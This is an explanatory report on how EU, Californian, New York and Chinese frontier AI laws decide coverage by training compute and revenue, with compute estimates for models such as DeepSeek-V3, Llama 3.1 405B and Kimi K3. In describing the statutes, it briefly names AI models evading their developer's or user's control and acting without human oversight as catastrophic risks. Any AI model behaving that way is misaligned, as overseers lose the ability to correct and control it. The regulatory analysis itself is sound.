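# Which AI models fall under the EU, Californian, New York and Chinese frontier AI rules

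## What brings a model or developer under each law

Frontier AI rules place safety and transparency duties on developers of the most capable general AI models, which can write, program and reason across many subjects. The European Union has the Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) of 2024. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) takes effect on 1 January 2027. China regulates generative AI through rules on the services that companies offer to the public in China. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek release models across borders, so one model can fall under several of these laws or only one.

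The EU, California and New York decide coverage mainly by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Each law sets a threshold above which it applies or is presumed to apply. The threshold is 10^25 operations for the EU's stricter tier and 10^26 for the two American states. Lawmakers favor compute because a developer can estimate it before training starts and because more of it has generally produced more capable models. But compute is only a proxy for capability. *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, a German trade article on the EU rules, argues that an efficiently designed model may acquire more dangerous capabilities on less compute than a wasteful model just above the threshold.

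### Training compute

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication on numbers stored in a form of scientific notation. FLOPS, with a capital S, usually stands for floating-point operations per second and describes a chip's speed. According to *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, people confuse the two surprisingly often, even in official documents. The compute thresholds in all three laws are measured in total operations, not operations per second.

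A language model consists of parameters, numerical values that determine how it turns an input into an output. During training a computer runs text through the model in small pieces called tokens (a word or part of a word), compares the model's prediction of the next token with the real one, and adjusts the parameters so that the right prediction becomes likelier. The cost therefore grows with the number of parameters and with the number of tokens, and engineers commonly estimate it as

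training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

The 6 is the sum of about two operations per parameter (one multiplication and one addition) to produce the prediction and about four more to work out the adjustment. The formula includes only active parameters because mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, and so need less compute than their size suggests.

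Under the formula, a hypothetical model with 100 billion active parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text would use an estimated 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly under the EU's stricter threshold. A model with five times the parameters and 35 trillion tokens would use 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP, slightly over the threshold in California and New York.

Someone who knows the hardware but not the model can also estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips, the training time, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that speed the chips reach in practice, known as utilisation. With a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second and 40 per cent utilisation, 10,000 chips need about seven hours to reach 10^23 FLOP, 29 days to reach 10^25 and 290 days to reach 10^26. Utilisation is the weak point of this calculation because developers seldom publish it and the result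 changes in proportion to it.

Both methods work best for pre-training, the long first run over a large body of text. Developers then fine-tune the model on smaller sets of examples and, in recent years, have also put it through reasoning training, which uses reinforcement learning to teach it to work through problems in long chains of steps. All three laws add at least some of this later compute to the original run, which can push a model over a threshold. If the invented model above, at 9 × 10^24, goes through reasoning training that takes another 2 × 10^24, its total is 1.1 × 10^25, which is over the EU line. The laws differ in their rules for modified models and for distillation (training one model on the outputs of another).

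### The European Union

The broader tier of the AI Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of distinct tasks and be built into other companies' products. The Act sets no compute threshold for this tier. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give an indicative threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models that generate language or turn text into images or video. A model above that threshold can still fall outside the tier if it does only one thing. *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* gives weather forecasting and speech transcription as examples. The guidelines give the Commission's interpretation of the Act, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret it authoritatively.

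The EU duties fall on the provider, roughly the company that develops a model and places it on the EU market under its own name, wherever its headquarters are. According to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*, the provider must document certain information and give it to the authorities and to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content.

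Article 53 of the Act reduces these duties for open-source models. A provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence, and publishes its parameters, architecture and information on its use, need not prepare the technical documentation or the information for downstream companies. The provider still needs the copyright policy and the training summary. An open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run, qualifies only if its licence also lets people use, modify and redistribute it freely. The exemption ends if the model enters the stricter tier.

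That stricter tier covers general-purpose models with systemic risk. Article 51 of the Act presumes that a model belongs there once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, because that much compute suggests capabilities on a par with the most advanced models. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. The provider may argue in the notification that the model, exceptionally and because of its particular characteristics, poses no systemic risk. It must substantiate that argument, and the Commission decides whether to accept it.

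The Commission may also place a model below the compute threshold in this tier, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts, if it finds that the model's capabilities or impact match those of models above the threshold. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria it should weigh, including the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, benchmark results and the model's market reach. The Act presumes that reach to be high once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. The alert route is very new. The panel has 60 members and had held its first meeting by the time enforcement started in August 2026, according to The Brussels Times.

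A compute figure below 10^25 FLOP does not by itself settle a model's EU status, because the Commission can still designate the model as posing systemic risk. The Commission must publish and update a list of systemic-risk models, where any designation would appear. A model above 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk until the Commission accepts a rebuttal.

Providers in the stricter tier must meet all the obligations of the broader tier. They must also evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack. Systemic risks include cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and help in causing chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear incidents.

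The same three dates apply to both tiers. The duties began on 2 August 2025 for models that reached the market from that day on. On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce them by investigating, ordering corrective measures and imposing fines (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Article 101 caps those fines at 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 are also covered but have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

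### California

SB 53 defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained using computing power "greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations", according to Counsel Stack's copy of the code. Developers cannot rebut this threshold. A foundation model is one that a developer trains on a broad data set, designs for generality of output and can adapt to a wide range of tasks. Because the threshold includes integer operations, it covers whole-number arithmetic that a count of FLOP alone would miss.

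The total counts the first training run together with any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change that the developer later makes to an earlier foundation model. The definition doesn't refer to what the model can do, so a model at 9.9 × 10^25 operations falls outside it however capable it is. California has no equivalent of the Commission's power to designate such a model.

A frontier developer is a person who has trained a frontier model, or who has started training one and intends to use enough compute to cross the threshold. A company can therefore become a frontier developer on the first day of a large training run, months before the model is finished. The most visible duty, the report that accompanies a release, applies only when the developer deploys the model. Deploying means making the model available to a third party for "use, modification, copying, or combination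 with other software", which covers both downloading the parameters and using the model through a paid interface. The definitions contain no exception for open-source models.

Heavier duties apply to a large frontier developer, meaning one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that share a common owner with it, so a small laboratory inside a large group counts as large. Revenue from any line of business is included. Because the test uses the previous year's revenue, a developer can move from one tier to the other on 1 January without training a new model.

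Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, and must report critical safety incidents to the state. It must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A large frontier developer must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, add summaries of its risk assessments to each transparency report, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from its internal use of its models.

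The statute defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition affects what a covered developer must assess but not which developers the law covers.

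### New York

New York's law has had two versions, and descriptions of the earlier one still circulate. The bill that the legislature passed in 2025 applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of over $100 million, and to some models distilled from them. It imposed duties on developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on such training. Bill S. 8828 repealed that text and replaced it with a new article. LegiPlex's *New York 2025-2026 Regular Session* (2026) records that S. 8828 became law on 27 March 2026.

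New York's new definitions follow California's almost word for word. Under New York Senate bill S. 8828, a frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, has revenue above $500 million. The bill removes the earlier spending tests and the separate provision on distilled models. The law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert on the change is accurately titled *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

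New York's revenue test applies only to a company that has already met the compute test, so a bank or retailer with more than $500 million in annual revenue is not a large frontier developer on that basis alone. Press summaries sometimes leave out the compute test. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, for instance, describes a large frontier developer as a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It also applies the law to large developers only, whereas S. 8828 puts duties on smaller frontier developers too. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that companies that only use, license, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers.

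Section 1425 limits the law to frontier models that a developer builds or deploys in New York, or that operate there, "in whole or in part". The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, a compliance guide, points out that being headquartered elsewhere does not exempt a developer, and "in part" is an easy condition to meet for a product that anyone can open in a browser. The law may also cover a downloaded frontier model that a New York company runs on its own servers, since the model arguably operates in the state even if its developer sells nothing there. No court or regulator had tested that reading by December 2026, when the law had yet to take effect. Accredited New York colleges and universities are exempt for academic research, as is the state's Empire AI research consortium.

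All frontier developers must publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model. At a minimum, the report must give the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A system card or model card (the technical document that developers often publish at release) satisfies the requirement if it contains this information. All frontier developers must also report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of establishing that it occurred or having reasonable grounds to believe it did. California allows 15 days, according to The Paypers. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

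In New York, large frontier developers must publish the same kind of framework as in California and provide summaries of internal-use risk, by default every three months. They must also register. From 1 January 2027, no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, and each must pay a share of that office's costs. The statement names the developer's owners and contacts and must be renewed at least every two years. The National Law Review reports that the registration portal is already open and that the department directs large developers to register by 1 January. The office must publish a list of the developers that have filed, but the list will depend on companies identifying themselves as large frontier developers.

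The attorney general may seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, but only for violations by a large frontier developer. A smaller frontier developer that skips its transparency report breaks the law but does not face that penalty.

When New York's law takes effect, its revenue test will use revenue from 2026. California's test will use the same year's revenue from that date, so the two states should put a developer in the same tier in 2027 unless New York's territorial clause excludes its models.

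### China

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since 15 August 2023, apply to companies that offer generative AI services to the public in mainland China, with no compute threshold. They exclude organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public. A provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register the service with the internet regulator, a step called filing. Even a modest-sized model behind a popular chatbot can therefore need a filing.

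| Law and tier | Compute line | Revenue test | Territory | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | Above 10^23 FLOP (indicative) | None | Models on the EU market | New models from 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026; models from before August 2025 by 2 August 2027 |
| EU, systemic-risk model | Above 10^25 FLOP (rebuttable presumption), or designation at any level | None | Models on the EU market | As above |
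| California, frontier developer | Above 10^26 operations | None | No territorial limit in the definitions | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| California, large frontier developer | Above 10^26 operations | Over $500 million in the preceding year, with affiliates | No territorial limit in the definitions | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York, frontier developer | Above 10^26 operations | None | Models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | From 1 January 2027 |
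| New York, large frontier developer | Above 10^26 operations | Over $500 million in the preceding year, with affiliates | Models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | From 1 January 2027, with registration by that date |
| China, public generative AI service | None | None | Services to the public in mainland China | In force since 15 August 2023 |

### Pressure on the triggers in late 2026

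The European Commission can amend the EU's 10^25 threshold by a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. They normally have three months to object, so a change adopted after early September 2026 would not ordinarily be in force by early December. The most recent overhaul of the AI Act, the "AI Omnibus", dealt with other matters. According to The Brussels Times, it postponed the rules on high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 and added bans on AI that generates non-consensual sexual images and child sexual abuse material. Enforcement of the general-purpose rules began on schedule.

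The Californian and New York figures are written into the statutes, so only the legislatures can change them. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. In New York, the new office can write rules to implement the act and must issue a yearly report from 2028 that may recommend amendments. Any change to SB 53 enacted in September 2026 would ordinarily take effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' survey of state laws, which postdates October 2026, still lists SB 53's duties as the framework, whistleblower protections and 15-day incident reports.

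The federal government is the more likely source of major change. Congress can override state law by statute, which lawyers call pre-emption, and the Trump administration has wanted state AI laws pre-empted since 2025. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the main attempts over the year to late November were an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement, none of them a statute. The December 2025 order told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and it cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. The Federal Trade Commission sought comment in July 2026 on the agency statement, which relies on a theory of implied pre-emption. Under that theory, a state law such as Colorado's AI Act gives way to the extent that it conflicts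 with a federal regulatory scheme.

Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state AI laws. His argument looks strong against the order, which threatens states with lawsuits and lost funding but repeals nothing. The commission's theory is harder to judge, because a court would have to find an actual conflict with federal law and none had ruled on this. Colorado replaced its act in May 2026, before any court decided the suits against it. Neither the order nor the proposal changed the compute or revenue test in California or New York.

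The leading federal bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), uses the same compute threshold as the states. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July 2026, and it covers only developers that train models above 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The bill's original text would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office said the bill would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). (Illinois's act, SB 315, starts in 2027 and adds outside audits.) Had the original version passed, it would have covered much the same models because the threshold is the same, and the main change would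 have been which government sets the duties.

On 19 November Trahan published an outline that changes the bill's preemption clause to "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises Politico's reporting that Trahan is ready to proceed without Obernolte, who had not signed on to the changes. By the end of November the full text had not appeared, and the hard question of who decides whether a state law is more protective was still open. Developers above 10^26 operations would probably face federal rules on top of the state ones. Neither version of the bill would change anything for developers below that threshold.

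Industry would prefer a single set of rules. Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, argued at a panel on 1 December that differing state requirements make things harder for companies that operate nationwide, especially smaller ones. That argument is stronger for laws on how businesses use AI, where states define products differently, than for the frontier laws of California and New York, whose definitions are nearly the same. The two frontier laws do differ on deadlines and registration, so a developer faces two sets of obligations in those areas.

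Keith (2026), reporting on that panel on 2 December in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, still described states as acting without comprehensive federal legislation. The FRONTIER Act will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it in a House and Senate with new Democratic majorities. New York's act will be in force by then.

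## Models whose developers published enough to calculate their compute

Some developers publish technical reports that give a model's size, the amount of text it trained on and, less often, the hours of chip time used in training. An outsider can estimate training compute from these numbers and compare it with the thresholds in EU, Californian and New York law. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, published enough to do this for DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, as did Meta for Llama 3.1 405B. For most of the large open-weight models of late 2026, one number is missing, usually the count of training tokens, so an outsider has to calculate instead how many tokens would put the model over a threshold.

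### The Commission's two methods

An annex to the European Commission's 2025 guidelines describes two ways to estimate compute, from the hardware and from the model's architecture. A provider may use either, or any other method that is accurate enough. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by time, peak speed and utilisation. If the number of chips changes during the run, the provider calculates each period separately and adds the results. One of the Commission's examples is an image generator that took 200,000 chip-hours on Nvidia A100s. With a peak speed of 3 × 10^14 operations per second and an assumed utilisation of 50 per cent, its compute is about 10^23 FLOP.

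The architecture method generally multiplies the number of full training passes through the model by the number of operations in each pass. For dense language models, which use every parameter to process every token, the Commission simplifies this to 6 × P × D, where P is the total number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The Commission made similar calculations for eight small models, with results between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, and drew on them when it chose 10^23 FLOP as the indicative threshold for general-purpose models. Every model discussed below is far above that threshold, so the only question is whether it also exceeds 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP.

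The Commission asks that a provider's compute estimate be accurate to within 30 per cent, in the provider's best judgement, and expects the provider to document its method and assumptions. *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), by the law firm WilmerHale, makes the same point about record-keeping. Providers do not have to publish those records, so outsiders depend on what developers choose to put in their technical reports.

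The Commission excludes some compute from the total, including exploratory research and failed experiments. DeepSeek also excludes earlier research and trial experiments from the chip hours it reports, so its published figure is close to what the EU wants to measure. The Commission gives every operation the same weight regardless of numerical precision. An 8-bit operation counts as one FLOP, just as a 16-bit operation does, although a chip can do about twice as many 8-bit operations per second. This matters when applying the hardware method to DeepSeek's chips.

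### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, with unusually full documentation. According to its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The architecture method gives

6 × 3.7 × 10^10 × 1.48 × 10^13 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

This is a third of the EU's 10^25 line and a thirtieth of the 10^26 line in California and New York.

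The result depends heavily on counting the 37 billion parameters used per token, not all 671 billion. Most of the parameters in a mixture-of-experts model sit in separate blocks called experts. At each layer, a small routing component picks only a few experts to process each token. Different tokens go to different experts, so all 671 billion parameters are trained over the whole run, but no token uses more than 37 billion of them.

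The Commission offers its short formula, in which P is the total number of parameters, only for dense models. Applying it to V3 with all 671 billion parameters gives 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 18 times too high and would wrongly place the model in the EU's systemic-risk tier. The longer rule behind the formula (passes times operations per pass) also gives the right answer for V3, because idle experts perform no operations.

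The chip hours allow a separate check. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, a variant of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, and reports these hours:

| Stage of training | H800 chip hours |
|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 |
| Post-training | 5,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 |

The total is about 10^10 chip-seconds. An H800 has a peak speed of roughly 2 × 10^15 operations per second on 8-bit numbers and half that on 16-bit numbers. DeepSeek used both formats, with much of the heavy multiplication in 8-bit. At full 8-bit speed throughout, the chips would have performed about 2 × 10^25 operations. The architecture method gives 3.3 × 10^24, so the chips ran at an implied 16 to 17 per cent of their 8-bit peak, or 33 per cent of their 16-bit peak.

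That share of the 8-bit peak is low but plausible, so the two figures for V3 are compatible. Chips in a large cluster spend much of their time moving data between one another, and a mixture-of-experts model needs a lot of that traffic. The formula also leaves out some real work, such as the part of the computation that grows with the length of the text. Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model that another company trained on faster-connected chips, reached about the same share of its 16-bit peak, as calculated in the next part of this section.

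The chip hours alone would not have shown whether V3 was above the EU line. At the 50 per cent utilisation that the Commission assumed for the image generator, the hardware method gives almost exactly 10^25 FLOP with the 8-bit peak and half as much with the 16-bit peak. The hours are enough to show that V3 was below the American line, because even chips running at their 8-bit peak for the whole period could have done only a fifth of 10^26 operations.

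Regulators could compare the two methods to check developers' declarations. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Commission's research centre, discusses agreement between measurement approaches as a way to verify compute, alongside whistleblower protection and monitoring of large computing clusters. The check is weaker for V3 than it would be in an inspection, because the token count and the chip hours both come from DeepSeek, and a company that wanted to mislead could adjust both. Still, the figures are consistent in detail. DeepSeek gives 180,000 chip hours per trillion tokens, which over 14.8 trillion tokens makes the 2.664 million hours it reports for pre-training. Its 2,048 chips would need 54 days for that, in line with its "less than two months". The famous cost of $5.576 million is not further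 evidence, because DeepSeek calculated it by multiplying its chip hours by an assumed rent of $2 per hour.

DeepSeek-V3's calculated compute of 3.3 × 10^24 is well below the EU's 10^25 threshold. The true figure would have to be three times as large to reach it, a far larger error than the 30 per cent the Commission tolerates. The total for R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek built on V3, is the same 3.3 × 10^24 plus the compute used for its reasoning training.

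### Llama 3.1 405B and the Chinese models above the EU line

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, is a dense model, so all 405 billion parameters are active. Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, and the formula gives

6 × 4.05 × 10^11 × 1.56 × 10^13 ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models, arrives at the same figure. It is nearly four times the EU line and a little over a third of the American one. The hardware method agrees here too. Meta's model card gives about 30.8 million hours on H100 chips, which at the 16-bit peak of roughly 10^15 operations per second would allow 1.1 × 10^26 operations, so the implied utilisation is about 35 per cent. (An analyst who forgot about utilisation would have put Llama over the line in California and New York.)

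Llama and V3 were trained on almost the same amount of text, and V3 has more total parameters, yet training Llama took more than eleven times the compute. Nearly all of the difference comes from active parameters, of which Llama has 405 billion and V3 has 37 billion. Regulators can therefore learn very little about which models exceed a compute threshold by ranking them by total parameters.

Several Chinese models are above 10^25, although DeepSeek-V3, the best-known example of training with little compute, is below it. Epoch AI's list of models above that line, which runs to about the middle of 2025, includes Doubao-pro from TikTok's owner ByteDance at 2.5 × 10^25, GLM-4 from the company now called Z.ai at 1.2 × 10^25, and Huawei's Pangu Ultra at 1.1 × 10^25. Epoch calculated all three from parameters and data, the same method it used for Llama, and gave them its highest precision label.

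The compute calculation for Pangu Ultra is the easiest to reproduce. Huawei describes Pangu Ultra as a dense model with 135 billion parameters trained on 13.2 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × 1.35 × 10^11 × 1.32 × 10^13 = 1.07 × 10^25 floating-point operations. It has about a fifth of V3's total parameters but took three times the compute. Its dense design put it over the 10^25 threshold. A mixture-of-experts model trained on the same text with a third of the active parameters would have stayed well under.

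The table shows how far each disclosed model is from the compute thresholds and whether a 30 per cent error in either direction would change its classification under the EU rules. It also includes DeepSeek V4 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B for comparison. Qwen-2.5 72B is a dense model whose compute Epoch AI treats as known and uses to test its other estimates.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of 10^25 | Multiple of 10^26 | Range at ±30 per cent | Place in the EU |
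|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 0.33 | 0.03 | 2.3–4.3 × 10^24 | Below the line |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 0.79 | 0.08 | 5.5–10.3 × 10^24 | Very probably below |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (pre-training) | 9.7 × 10^24 | 0.97 | 0.10 | 6.8–12.6 × 10^24 | On the line |
| Pangu Ultra | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.1 | 0.11 | 0.8–1.4 × 10^25 | Probably above |
| GLM-4 | 1.2 × 10^25 | 1.2 | 0.12 | 0.8–1.6 × 10^25 | Probably above |
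| Doubao-pro | 2.5 × 10^25 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 1.8–3.3 × 10^25 | Above the line |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3.8 | 0.38 | 2.7–4.9 × 10^25 | Above the line |

A 30 per cent margin may be too narrow for some of these estimates. In the notes to its wider database, Epoch AI claims only that records marked "Confident", its best grade there, are right to within a factor of three. If that margin applied to the three Chinese models above the EU line, even Doubao-pro could have used as little as 8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below it. Llama would stay above the line. But the factor of three covers a whole category of records, and it is much too wide for a model whose developer has published both parameter and token counts. Pangu Ultra's inputs are exact enough that most of the remaining doubt is about what the formula omits, such as later fine-tuning, which would push the total up. The estimates for GLM-4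 and Doubao-pro rest on Epoch's reading of less complete disclosures, and GLM-4 is close enough to the line that an error could put it on the other side.

On these figures, neither of the two American laws covers any of the seven models, because all of them fall below the 10^26 threshold. Llama is the closest and would need 2.6 times its calculated compute to reach it.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro

DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, according to the company's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The formula gives 6 × 4.9 × 10^10 × 3.3 × 10^13, or 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 3 per cent below the EU line. Mistakenly using total parameters would matter even more here than with V3, because the result, 3.2 × 10^26, is over the American line as well as the EU one.

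Rounding in the published numbers cannot close the gap by itself. Even with 49.5 billion and 33.5 trillion, the highest values that would round to the published ones, the formula would give 9.95 × 10^24. But the formula is an approximation, and its errors are about as large as the gap. It overcounts by including the table that turns each token into a list of numbers, since table lookups need no multiplication. With the vocabulary and dimensions that DeepSeek gives, the table holds about 0.9 billion parameters, or 2 per cent of the active total. The formula also leaves out an extra module that DeepSeek trains to predict one token further ahead, which adds perhaps a few per cent to the work.

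DeepSeek also reports that sudden spikes in the model's error interrupted the run. At first it responded by rolling the model back to an earlier state. It then developed a remedy that sends some data through the model an extra time after a spike. The company calls the remedy's overall overhead negligible but does not say how much compute was lost in the rollbacks. This extra compute would not have mattered for V3.

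Post-training adds to V4 Pro's compute, and about one trillion more training tokens, 3 per cent of the pre-training text, would take the total over 10^25 operations. DeepSeek fine-tuned a separate specialist version for each of several fields, such as mathematics, coding and work as an agent, applied reinforcement learning to each, and then trained a single model to imitate them all. It gives no compute figure for any of this. V3's post-training took only about 0.2 per cent of the chip hours, and V4 Pro would need a share about fifteen times as large to cross the threshold. That is quite possible for a model built around long reasoning, though how much of the specialists' training counts towards the total depends partly on how the EU treats distillation.

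The published count also covers only the preview. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, lists a preview of 24 April 2026 and an official version of 13 August. Any training that DeepSeek did in between adds to the 9.7 × 10^24 operations, and about 3% more would reach the EU line of 10^25. The August model is more likely above that line than below it, but the published numbers are not enough to show this. The American line of 10^26 is about ten times higher than the published count.

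The EU's two-week notification rule applies as soon as a provider learns that its model will cross the threshold, which is hard to judge in a case this close. DeepSeek must have known the planned size and token count well before the run ended, and it could have calculated 9.7 × 10^24 in advance. Erben and colleagues propose that the duty to notify should arise when a developer commits the resources for pre-training, and that the rules should be clearer about what counts as reasonable certainty that a model will exceed the threshold. Any definition would be difficult to apply to a plan that ends 3 per cent below the threshold, with an unspecified amount of reinforcement learning to follow. The Commission's 30 per cent margin does not help, because it concerns the accuracy of the estimate and does not change the threshold.

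DeepSeek V4 Flash, the smaller model in the V4 series, has 13 billion active parameters and was trained on 32 trillion tokens, which works out to 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. That is less than DeepSeek V3 used, although V4 Flash was trained on more than twice as much text.

### Open-weight models with no published token count

Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and MiMo-V2.6-Pro, from the Chinese companies Moonshot AI, Z.ai and Xiaomi, are three of the strongest open-weight models of October 2026. Their active parameter counts are public, but their training token counts are not. The same is true of Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral. Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* lists total and active parameters for all four. Rearranging the compute formula as tokens = threshold ÷ (6 × active parameters) gives the number of training tokens at which each model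 would cross the threshold.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Tokens to reach 10^25 | Tokens to reach 10^26 | Compute at 33 trillion tokens (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 16 trillion | 160 trillion | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| Mistral Large 4, high figure | 1.05 trillion | 52 billion | 32 trillion | 321 trillion | 1.03 × 10^25 |
| Mistral Large 4, low figure | 1.05 trillion | 49 billion | 34 trillion | 340 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 |
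| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 1.0 trillion | 42 billion | 40 trillion | 397 trillion | 8.3 × 10^24 |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | 40 billion | 42 trillion | 417 trillion | 7.9 × 10^24 |

The last column assumes that each developer used as much text as DeepSeek did for V4 Pro. That is a guess, but token counts for other models give it some support. V3 and Llama, both from 2024, used about 15 trillion tokens. Two of the eight models in the annex to the Commission's 2025 guidelines used 36 trillion, although they are very small, and both V4 models used 32 or 33 trillion. A 2026 flagship is unlikely to have trained on much less than 30 trillion tokens and may well have trained on more, since developers can repeat their best data or add synthetic text.

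Kimi K3 is very probably above 10^25. It would be below only if Moonshot had trained it, its largest model, on under 16 trillion tokens, half of what DeepSeek used for V4 Pro. Even the older and smaller corpus DeepSeek used for V3 would have brought K3 to 9.2 × 10^24 before any post-training. K3 is probably below the American threshold of 10^26, although it has the smallest margin of the four models. Reaching that threshold would have taken 160 trillion tokens, nearly five times the V4 Pro corpus, or an enormous amount of reinforcement learning.

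GLM-5.3 and MiMo-V2.6-Pro are probably below the EU line of 10^25 FLOP, though this is less certain than for V3. If each was pre-trained on 33 trillion tokens, the amount DeepSeek used, GLM-5.3 is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP short of the line and MiMo 1.7 × 10^24. Pre-training alone would take them over it only if their developers used a fifth to a quarter more text than that, but heavy post-training could also make up the difference. Token counts from the two companies would remove most of the uncertainty. Neither model can plausibly be near 10^26 FLOP.

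The smaller open models are easier to classify. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with 16 billion active parameters, would need about 104 trillion tokens to reach 10^25, and GLM-5.3-Flash, with 18 billion, would need about 93 trillion. Both almost certainly fall only in the EU's broader tier, unless the Commission designates them.

### Mistral Large 4

Mistral Large 4 would cross the compute threshold with almost exactly as much training text as DeepSeek used for V4 Pro, so the uncertainty in its active parameter count matters. Gerke's *Large 4* gives about 49 billion active parameters for the preview Mistral published on 6 October 2026. news.at's *Mistral Large 4* reports that the model card gives about 52 billion for the version whose weights Mistral released on 29 October. According to the card, the active count is small for so large a model because each step runs only four of 128 experts, plus one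 that all tokens share.

If the model has 49 billion active parameters, its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP at 34 trillion tokens. If it has 52 billion, it passes at 32 trillion. With a corpus the size of DeepSeek's, it would be just under the threshold at 49 billion parameters and just over it at 52 billion.

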